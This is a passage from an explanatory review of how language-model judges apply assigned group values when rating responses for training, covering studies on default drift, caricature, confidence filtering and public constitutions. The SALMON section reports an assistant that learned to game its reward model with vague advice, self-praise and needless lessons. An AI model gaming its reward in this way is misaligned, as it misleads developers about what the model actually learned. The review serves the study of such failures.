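| Past choices and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Explanations helped the most, probably because they state what the person cares about in words that a language model can use. Screen activity made the judges worse. Giving the judges more than four examples improved accuracy only a little.

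The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples. It improved from 48.2 to 58.1 percent on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness.

However, the judges' average accuracy across all setups wasn't significantly better than always predicting the person's most common label. The published averages imply that this rule is right about 50 percent of the time on harmlessness and 47 percent on helpfulness, so the recommended setup would beat it by 8 or 9 points. But He and colleagues picked that setup from 64 after seeing how all of them did on the same test items, so some of its lead is probably luck. Testing it on new comparisons would show how much of the lead remains.

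The judges were also less accurate for people who disagreed more often with the other annotators. The correlation between disagreement and accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. People who often disagree need the method most, because a judge with no information about a person already serves those who share the consensus fairly well.

### Scoring by attribute

A judge that interprets a standpoint, assesses two responses and picks one in a single step can let its default values in at any point. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, take the last step away from it. In their method, few-shot comparative regression, the judge only scores the responses and a formula makes the choice:

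1. The developer describes the standpoint as a target between 0 and 1 on several attributes, such as care, liberty and authority.
2. For each attribute, the judge receives a definition, both responses and five similar examples with known scores.
3. The judge writes a short reason and then scores both responses on that attribute.
4. The formula picks the response whose scores are closest to the target.

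The distance between a response and the target is:

distance = √((score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …)

Suppose an 18-year-old asks whether to turn down a place at art school because their parents object. Response A advises them to respect their parents' decision, and the judge scores it 0.8 for authority and 0.3 for liberty. Response B advises them to decide for themselves and scores 0.2 and 0.9. Two users with different values get different verdicts:

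| User's target | Distance from A | Distance from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority 0.9, liberty 0.4 | √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14 | √(0.49 + 0.25) = 0.86 | A |
| Authority 0.2, liberty 0.8 | √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78 | √(0 + 0.01) = 0.10 | B |

The judge scores the responses once, and each further user takes only some arithmetic. The formula also penalises a response that goes too far. For a user whose target for authority is 0.6, a response that demands total obedience and scores 1.0 is further from the target than one that scores 0.7. This guards against caricature, as long as the target is right. A developer who doesn't know how much weight Catholics give to authority may base the target on a stereotype.

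Adams and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, one of 336 scenarios with responses labelled for six moral values and one of 500 scenarios with responses labelled for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length. They compared it with a judge that read a description of the target in its prompt and chose directly. Random choice would get about half the items right.

| Dataset and judge | Description in the prompt | Comparative regression |
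|---|---|---|
| Moral values, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Response qualities, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Response qualities, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method won every comparison, but on moral values it gained only 3 or 4 points and still got about 41 percent of the items wrong. Using a much larger model barely helped with moral values, although it helped a lot with qualities such as length. Some of the errors may be in the answer key, which combines the labels of only three crowd workers per response. The targets were random combinations of scores, and real people's values may be easier or harder to match.

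There is some evidence that comparative regression reduces default drift. It was about equally accurate for high and low targets, while the judge that chose directly did worse when the target called for responses that scored low on every attribute, because it preferred high-scoring ones. Adding examples to the direct prompt brought no clear benefit, so the improvement doesn't come from the examples alone.

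A judge's default values can still affect the scores themselves. A judge that shared GPT-4's idea of compassion in Rajesh's dilemma would give a high score for care to the advice to eat meat in secret, and the formula would then use that mistaken score.

### Knowing when not to rate

If a profile says too little about a person, the judge can only guess. Dong and colleagues asked judges in 2024 to state how certain they were of each prediction, from 1 to 100, and treated a score of at least 80 as confident. A developer could then keep the confident ratings and discard the rest, or ask people to rate those items. These are GPT-4's results:

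| Dataset | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise | Share of cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between chatbot responses | 90% (108 of 120) | 70% | 88% |
| American opinion survey | 80% (385 of 480) | 60% | 84% |
| Reactions to distressing news | 100% (4 of 4) | 59% | 99% |

Keeping only the judgments a model was confident about raised accuracy by about 20 points on the first two datasets, but it discarded more than four fifths of the cases. Llama 3 70B was confident about 45 percent of the survey questions but got only 71 percent of those right. GPT-3.5 was right about 57 percent of the time whether it was confident or not, so its confidence was no guide to its accuracy. Letting the judges declare a tie didn't work as a substitute, because they rarely chose that option.

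The cases that remain may also be ones where the person's values make little difference. The researchers repeated the test with only the person's religion in the profile. On the survey, GPT-4 was then confident about 10 questions instead of 480, which is appropriate with so little information. On the chatbot preferences, it was still confident about 92 comparisons and got 88 percent of them right. One response was often plainly better than the other, so the prediction hardly depended on whose preference it was.

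So most of those 92 comparisons are probably not contested. A developer who keeps only confident ratings could end up with very accurate training data that contains almost nothing specific to the assigned standpoint. To find out, the developer would have to count how many contested pairs remain. People from the group could then rate the contested pairs that the judge skipped.

### Adding models for particular communities

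A developer can also supplement the judge with other models that represent a community's views better than the judge does. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes six small models, each trained further on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. Each one comments on a question. A larger model then picks the comment that best reflects the assigned value or group and uses it to write an answer.

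In one test, ChatGPT judged whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. Comments from the small models raised its accuracy from 60 to 73 percent. In another test, ChatGPT predicted a demographic group's most common answer to survey questions, and the comments raised its accuracy from 53 to 56 percent. The gain was largest for political parties, at 8 percentage points, as the small models' training material would suggest.

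Neither test involved rating responses. The larger model also still selects the comment that represents a group, so its own assumptions about that group can determine the outcome. Training on partisan media could also lead a model to caricature a group's views instead of drifting toward its own defaults.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the separate models with one small model that learns to present several perspectives in the same answer. That suits an assistant that should cover a range of views, but a judge has to apply only its assigned standpoint.

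### Retraining the judge to follow its prompt

The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned judges suggested that instruction tuning may make judges harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from previous ones. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which also came with examples, it reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24. The loss seems specific to tasks in which the prompt has to override what the model would otherwise expect.

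The researchers propose a different kind of training, which starts from the base model. Each training text describes a task and then gives a series of inputs and outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers in random order. The model learns to predict each output from everything before it. It has only the description to go on for the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers, and then by adjusting to the source as more outputs appear. The training data cover more than 90 tasks, some of which the researchers held back for testing.

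Two of the held-back tasks are especially relevant to judges. In one, the model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey. In the other, it predicts which chatbot response a person preferred.

| Task and model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Survey answers, Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Survey answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
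| Chatbot preferences, Gemma 3 12B | 38.0% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| Chatbot preferences, Qwen3 14B | 52.0% | 46.3% | 51.4% |
| Chatbot preferences, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 39.5% | 38.9% |

On survey answers, Spectrum Tuning beat instruction tuning by 2 to 4 points in every model. On chatbot preferences, the task closest to judging, it beat instruction tuning only in Qwen. Spectrum Tuning mostly recovers abilities the base model already had and seldom improves on them by much.

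Spectrum Tuning has a clearer benefit for the models' probabilities. On the survey questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma's confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 points on average, compared with less than 1 point after Spectrum Tuning. A developer who discards uncertain ratings needs confidence that tracks accuracy. The retrained models also matched the spread of opinion in survey data from many countries much more closely than the instruction-tuned ones did, which could help a judge report that a country is divided.

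The retrained models were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and a judge needs those abilities to understand the responses it rates. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, so the results may differ for today's strongest judges.

### When a judge should ignore its persona

A more responsive judge isn't better at everything. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models the reference answers and had them judge whether other answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. They then gave some of the judges six personas, including a strict one, a lenient one and one concerned with safety.

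Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32 and 89.40 percent with every persona. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied far more, falling from 86.8 to 76.6 percent with the lenient persona, which told it to forgive errors.

A developer would want the stability Qwen showed here, because a wrong sum is wrong whoever marks it. If Qwen were just as stable when told to rate advice on forgiveness as a Christian and then as a secular therapist, that would be default drift. The experiment doesn't show that Qwen would do this, because the personas represented marking styles, not value systems. The range could also be small because individual verdicts changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

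Written reasoning has a similar trade-off. It helped GPT-4.1-Mini find the relevant values in a long profile, but it also gave personas more influence in *SLMJURY*. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points across the personas when it gave a one-word verdict, but by 11.7 points when it reasoned first, mainly because the strict persona led it to reject correct answers.

A developer who chooses a judge only for its resistance to personas may get one that ignores assigned standpoints, but training a judge to be responsive may make it grade arithmetic leniently when asked. Laddha and colleagues' test measures only resistance to personas, so a developer would also need to test the judge on contested pairs.

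The two kinds of question often arise in the same response. An answer for a Muslim user may misquote a hadith and also treat prayer as mere stress relief. Scoring by attribute could keep these problems apart. The judge would check the quotation with no persona in its prompt and score the religious framing separately, so that the user's values could affect only the framing score. None of these studies tried this combination.

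## What unfaithful judging does to the trained model

A judge that only partly applies an assigned standpoint still gives every answer a rating, so a developer can train on its ratings without noticing the problem. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect on the trained assistant.

### An illustration

Suppose that the judge's score for an answer blends the score that the assigned group would give with the score that the judge gives by default:

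judge's score = a × group's score + (1 − a) × default score

If a is 1, the judge is faithful, and if a is 0, it ignores the assignment. Training then follows the formula from Liu and colleagues, with b as the weight of the penalty on change:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/b)

With two answers, X and Y, only the gap between their scores matters. If g is the group's gap (its score for X minus its score for Y) and d is the default gap, then:

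trained odds of X = starting odds × e^((a·g + (1 − a)·d)/b)

Now suppose that a developer trains one copy of a model for group G and another for group H. Dividing the first model's odds by the second's cancels the starting odds and the default term:

odds in G's model ÷ odds in H's model = e^(a·(g for G − g for H)/b)

The exponent is *a* times what it would be with a faithful judge, so the two models' log odds differ by only *a* times the intended amount. Both models also shift toward the judge's defaults, by (1 − *a*)·*d*/*b*.

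For example, let X be the scriptural answer about forgiving a friend and Y the therapeutic one. G is a devout group that scores X two points above Y, H is a secular group that scores X two points below Y, and the judge's default puts X one point below Y. The model initially gives both answers equally often, and b is 1.

| Judge | Score gap for G | G's model gives X | Score gap for H | H's model gives X |
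|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (a = 1) | +2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| Half drift (a = 0.5) | +0.5 | 62% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Mostly drift (a = 0.25) | −0.25 | 44% | −1.25 | 22% |
| Complete drift (a = 0) | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |
| Caricature (a = 1.5) | +3.5 | 97% | −2.5 | 8% |

With half drift, G's model gives the scriptural answer 26 percentage points less often than it should, while H's model is off by 6. G's error is larger because its gap is 3 points from the default, while H's is 1 point away. If a falls below one third, training makes G's model favor the opposite answer to the one G prefers. The secular users might not notice anything wrong, so a developer who tested the method mainly on them could conclude that it works.

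A smaller penalty doesn't help, because it magnifies whichever preference the scores contain. With b at 0.1, the model trained with the half-faithful judge gives G's preferred answer 99 percent of the time, but the model trained with the a = 0.25 judge gives it only 8 percent of the time.

The assistant's starting behaviour can make drift worse. The assistant may begin with the same defaults as its judge, especially if the two are copies of one model. If it starts by giving X 27 percent of the time, faithful judging raises that to 73 percent for G, but half drift raises it only to 38 percent. Tied scores leave the starting odds unchanged.

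In principle, a developer could undo the drift by subtracting (1 − a) times the default score from the judge's score and dividing the result by a. The default score is easy to get from an unconditioned run, but estimating a requires ratings from the group, and real judges probably don't have a single value of a. A judge might be faithful on money but drift on marriage, and a correction based on the average a would then be wrong for both.

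### What caricature does

In this model, caricature means that a is above 1, so the judge exaggerates the distance between the group and the judge's own defaults. Occhipinti and colleagues found an example of this, in which judges shifted their offensiveness ratings too far for a Black rater. With a above 1, the two trained models end up further apart than the groups are.

Caricature, the last row of the table, gives most members of G their preferred answer more often, but it gives dissenters theirs less often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 points describes a group in which 88 percent prefer X and 12 percent prefer Y. With these settings, faithful judging makes the model give the two answers in the same proportions. Caricature cuts Y from 12 to 3 percent of answers, so the members who prefer Y almost never get it.

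Caricature can also create differences between products made for different groups when the groups themselves don't differ. If a group has no preference between two answers but the judge scores them 2 points apart, training turns an even split into 88 to 12. Users who see only the version made for them could not easily discover this.

### Principles the judge reads during training

The illustration assumes that changing the judge's instructions affects the trained model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this. Its reward model reads a list of principles along with the question and the response, so a developer can change what it rewards without retraining it.

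To teach the reward model to use the list, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of responses under one principle at a time. They also wrote a negative version of each principle. The negative version of the principle on concise answers, for example, favors responses that avoid addressing the task directly. The reward model therefore sometimes had to prefer the response most people would call worse, which gave it practice on something like contested pairs.

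The researchers used this reward model to train an assistant from Llama 2 70B. In early runs, the assistant learned to earn high scores by giving vague advice, praising its own answers and adding unnecessary lessons. The researchers added a principle against each habit to the list and found the three additions "markedly effective". In a separate proof of concept, they used different principles to make the assistant more helpful, honest or harmless.

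This is good evidence that a judge's written instructions can shape the model it trains, but it doesn't show fidelity to anyone's values, because the researchers wrote all 31 principles themselves and the principles didn't represent any group. They evaluated the assistant mainly with GPT-4 on standard chatbot tests and left human evaluation for later. Sun and colleagues describe the method as giving "full control" over the reward model's preferences, but suppressing self-praise is much easier than applying a religious or political outlook.

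### A constitution from the public

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on principles that did come from a group. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own. The sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles for the model's constitution.

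The researchers interpreted the public's views when they rewrote the statements, and the judge interpreted them again when it applied the rewritten statements. The published evaluations, including one of political ideology, tested the finished model but did not test whether the judge's verdicts matched what the participants had meant. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

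*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public model's performance as equal or superior to that of a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. This is reassuring about the model's quality, but it doesn't show that the model learned the public's values. Two models trained on different constitutions may behave alike because the texts agree, or because the judge applied its own defaults in both cases. Participants could have helped separate these explanations by choosing between responses that the two constitutions would rank differently.

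### Contested issues in a hundred countries

A more recent example is *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5. The researchers present it as a blueprint for sovereign AI, an organisation's ability to build and govern its own AI. They replaced the original model's values with those of the Public AI Constitution, an open project that anyone can contribute to.

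One stage of training uses contested issues from more than 100 countries:

1. Human experts collected the issues, such as Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention and Thailand's Marriage Equality Act.
2. The researchers used the constitution to generate a policy for each issue automatically, and reviewed some of the policies by hand.
3. Testing software produced questions designed to draw out a biased or evasive answer. One asks for help arguing that the withdrawal proves Turkey is "a barbaric country that hates women".
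4. The training rewarded answers that met the policy's requirements.

The policies penalise a model for refusing to engage just because an issue is sensitive, so it can't earn a good score by avoiding the question. The Turkish policy also bars the model from engaging in partisan advocacy, dismissing the user's viewpoint or claiming that all of Turkish society holds one position. The standard in every country is balance, so the training isn't meant to make the model answer as most Turks or Thais would.

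Training changed the model's behaviour a great deal, which shows that the defaults a model brings to training are not fixed. On the report's test of political neutrality, Qwen3.5 scored 51.5 out of 100, a version retrained on constitutional preferences scored 85.3, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3. On a test of geopolitical questions graded by five language models, the retrained model gained roughly 75 points out of 100.

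It is less clear whether the new answers suit people in those countries. Chen and colleagues conclude from the rise in rewards during training that the model learned to give culturally appropriate responses. This rise shows that the model got better at satisfying the judge. For this stage, they describe experts collecting issues and researchers reviewing policies, but don't mention residents of Turkey or Thailand checking the judge's verdicts.

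The report explains how the researchers screened their judges in general. They had the judges score the same answer several times and compared the variation in those scores with the differences between answers. They calibrated the judges separately against the preferences of subject-matter experts, because the screening test can't show that a reward reflects the intended preference. A judge that fell back entirely on its own values would still do well on the screening test if it applied them consistently.

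### Following a preference into the trained model

No single published experiment appears to have measured how faithfully a judge applies a human group's values, trained models on the judge's ratings and then asked the group about the results. The nearest experiment, in Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gave a judge a favourite animal, such as the elephant, either by telling the judge that it loved the animal or by training the preference into it. A small model then wrote lists of invented words or numbers that never named the animals, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to it.

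For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, using judges with different favourite animals. After 80 training steps, they measured how far apart the two copies' own animal preferences had moved. They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two as invalid. In 17 of the remaining 46, the model's preference reliably shifted toward its judge's favourite animal.

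The design separates what the two judges' scores share from how they differ, as the illustration separates the default term from the assigned one. The shared part was 10 to 100 or more times larger than the difference, and in most combinations both models moved in the same direction by different amounts. When the researchers removed the difference from the scores used in training, the models' preferences no longer moved apart, which shows that the difference had caused the divergence.

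These proportions are weak evidence about judges of religious or political advice. A love of elephants gives a judge almost no basis for evaluating a list of nonsense words, whereas two answers about abortion differ in exactly what the assigned standpoint concerns. The shared part includes ordinary effects of training, such as learning the required format, as well as anything resembling default values. The shifts were also small, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7 percent.

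The experiment is more useful as a warning against testing only the judge. Judges that Kim and Choi trained on direct comparisons of two animals kept the right preference on new comparisons. But the preference had much less influence on how they scored the lists, and in three combinations it failed to reach the trained model as before. Kim and Choi call holding a preference and passing it on "different questions". Similarly, a judge might pass a test on contested pairs and still fail to convey the assigned values when it judges the responses a model produces in training.

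Some judges' scores also depended more on the animal's name than on the attitude toward it. Telling these judges to hate an animal produced mostly the same preferences among numbers as telling them to love it. If names of human groups work the same way, part of a judge's shift could come from the group's name, regardless of what the prompt adds about the group's values.

A judge's default values may also spread through ratings that have nothing to do with values. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges can pass traits to neutral models through preference labels alone, although each label carries only one bit. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so the risk may be greatest when a developer uses the same model as judge and trainee.

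To run a direct experiment on human values, researchers would choose several judges that differ in measured fidelity to the same group, train a copy of one model on each judge's ratings, and have members of the group compare the results. If the illustration is roughly right, less faithful judges should produce models that differ less between groups, and the groups furthest from the defaults should lose the most. The researchers should also test whether users can correct the trained model with a prompt, since Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training makes models harder to steer.

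### Evidence and authority

Even if a judge is perfectly accurate, whether its ratings can replace the group's own depends on Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority. Evidence gives a developer a reason to believe something, such as that a community finds a joke offensive. Authority gives the developer a reason to act on a decision, even if the developer disagrees with it and there is no correct answer.

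A single rater has no such authority. Coyne suggests that a panel can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, which would make the panel resemble a small legislature.

Coyne allows that someone might be good at detecting a community's beliefs without representing it, and the same could be true of a simulated judge. For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating ratings as evidence of community standards, so an accurate judge would serve the same purpose as an opinion poll. On politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends treating ratings as an exercise of authority, and a judge doesn't gain that authority by predicting people's ratings accurately.

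Replacing a group with a simulated judge takes away its members' say in the training, even if the judge gives the same verdicts and produces the same assistant. Members of a real panel can ask questions, change their minds after hearing each other, or refuse to let a developer train on their views. A simulation only predicts what they would have decided under conditions the developer chose, and its accuracy on new questions remains an assumption until someone asks the group.

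A group might still give a judge some authority by choosing to use it. Coyne points out that governments delegate decisions to independent agencies. A church could similarly test a judge, approve the text it applies and keep the right to overrule it. The ratings would then have authority because the church had granted it, and the judge's accuracy would be a good reason to grant it. Catholics could do this, but conservatives and women have no body that could decide for all of them.

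The collective constitution is an intermediate case. The public chose the rules, and in Coyne's analysis the model extends the public's judgment by applying them. Default drift weakens that claim, because the participants never voted for the part of each score that comes from the judge's own values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also describes the process as a form of majority rule, and Coyne notes that people accept losing a vote more easily when they can expect to win on other issues. A small religious community may lose on most of the issues it cares about, and so have less reason than other participants to accept the result.

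National constitutions face the same difficulty. Beltoft and colleagues argue that a public programme such as Denmark's can claim democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot, and that a country without its own constitution is left with the values of the leading model providers. But if the judge that applies the Danish text comes from one of those providers, any drift from the text brings the provider's values back into the ratings. Danish citizens would need to check the judge's verdicts as well as the constitution's wording.

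Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents raters as independent while keeping control of the outcome, so that the raters appear responsible for harmful answers. A developer would do the same by advertising simulated ratings as a community's own choice. If the assistant then told a Muslim user something offensive to Muslims, the developer could blame "Muslim ratings" that a language model had produced.
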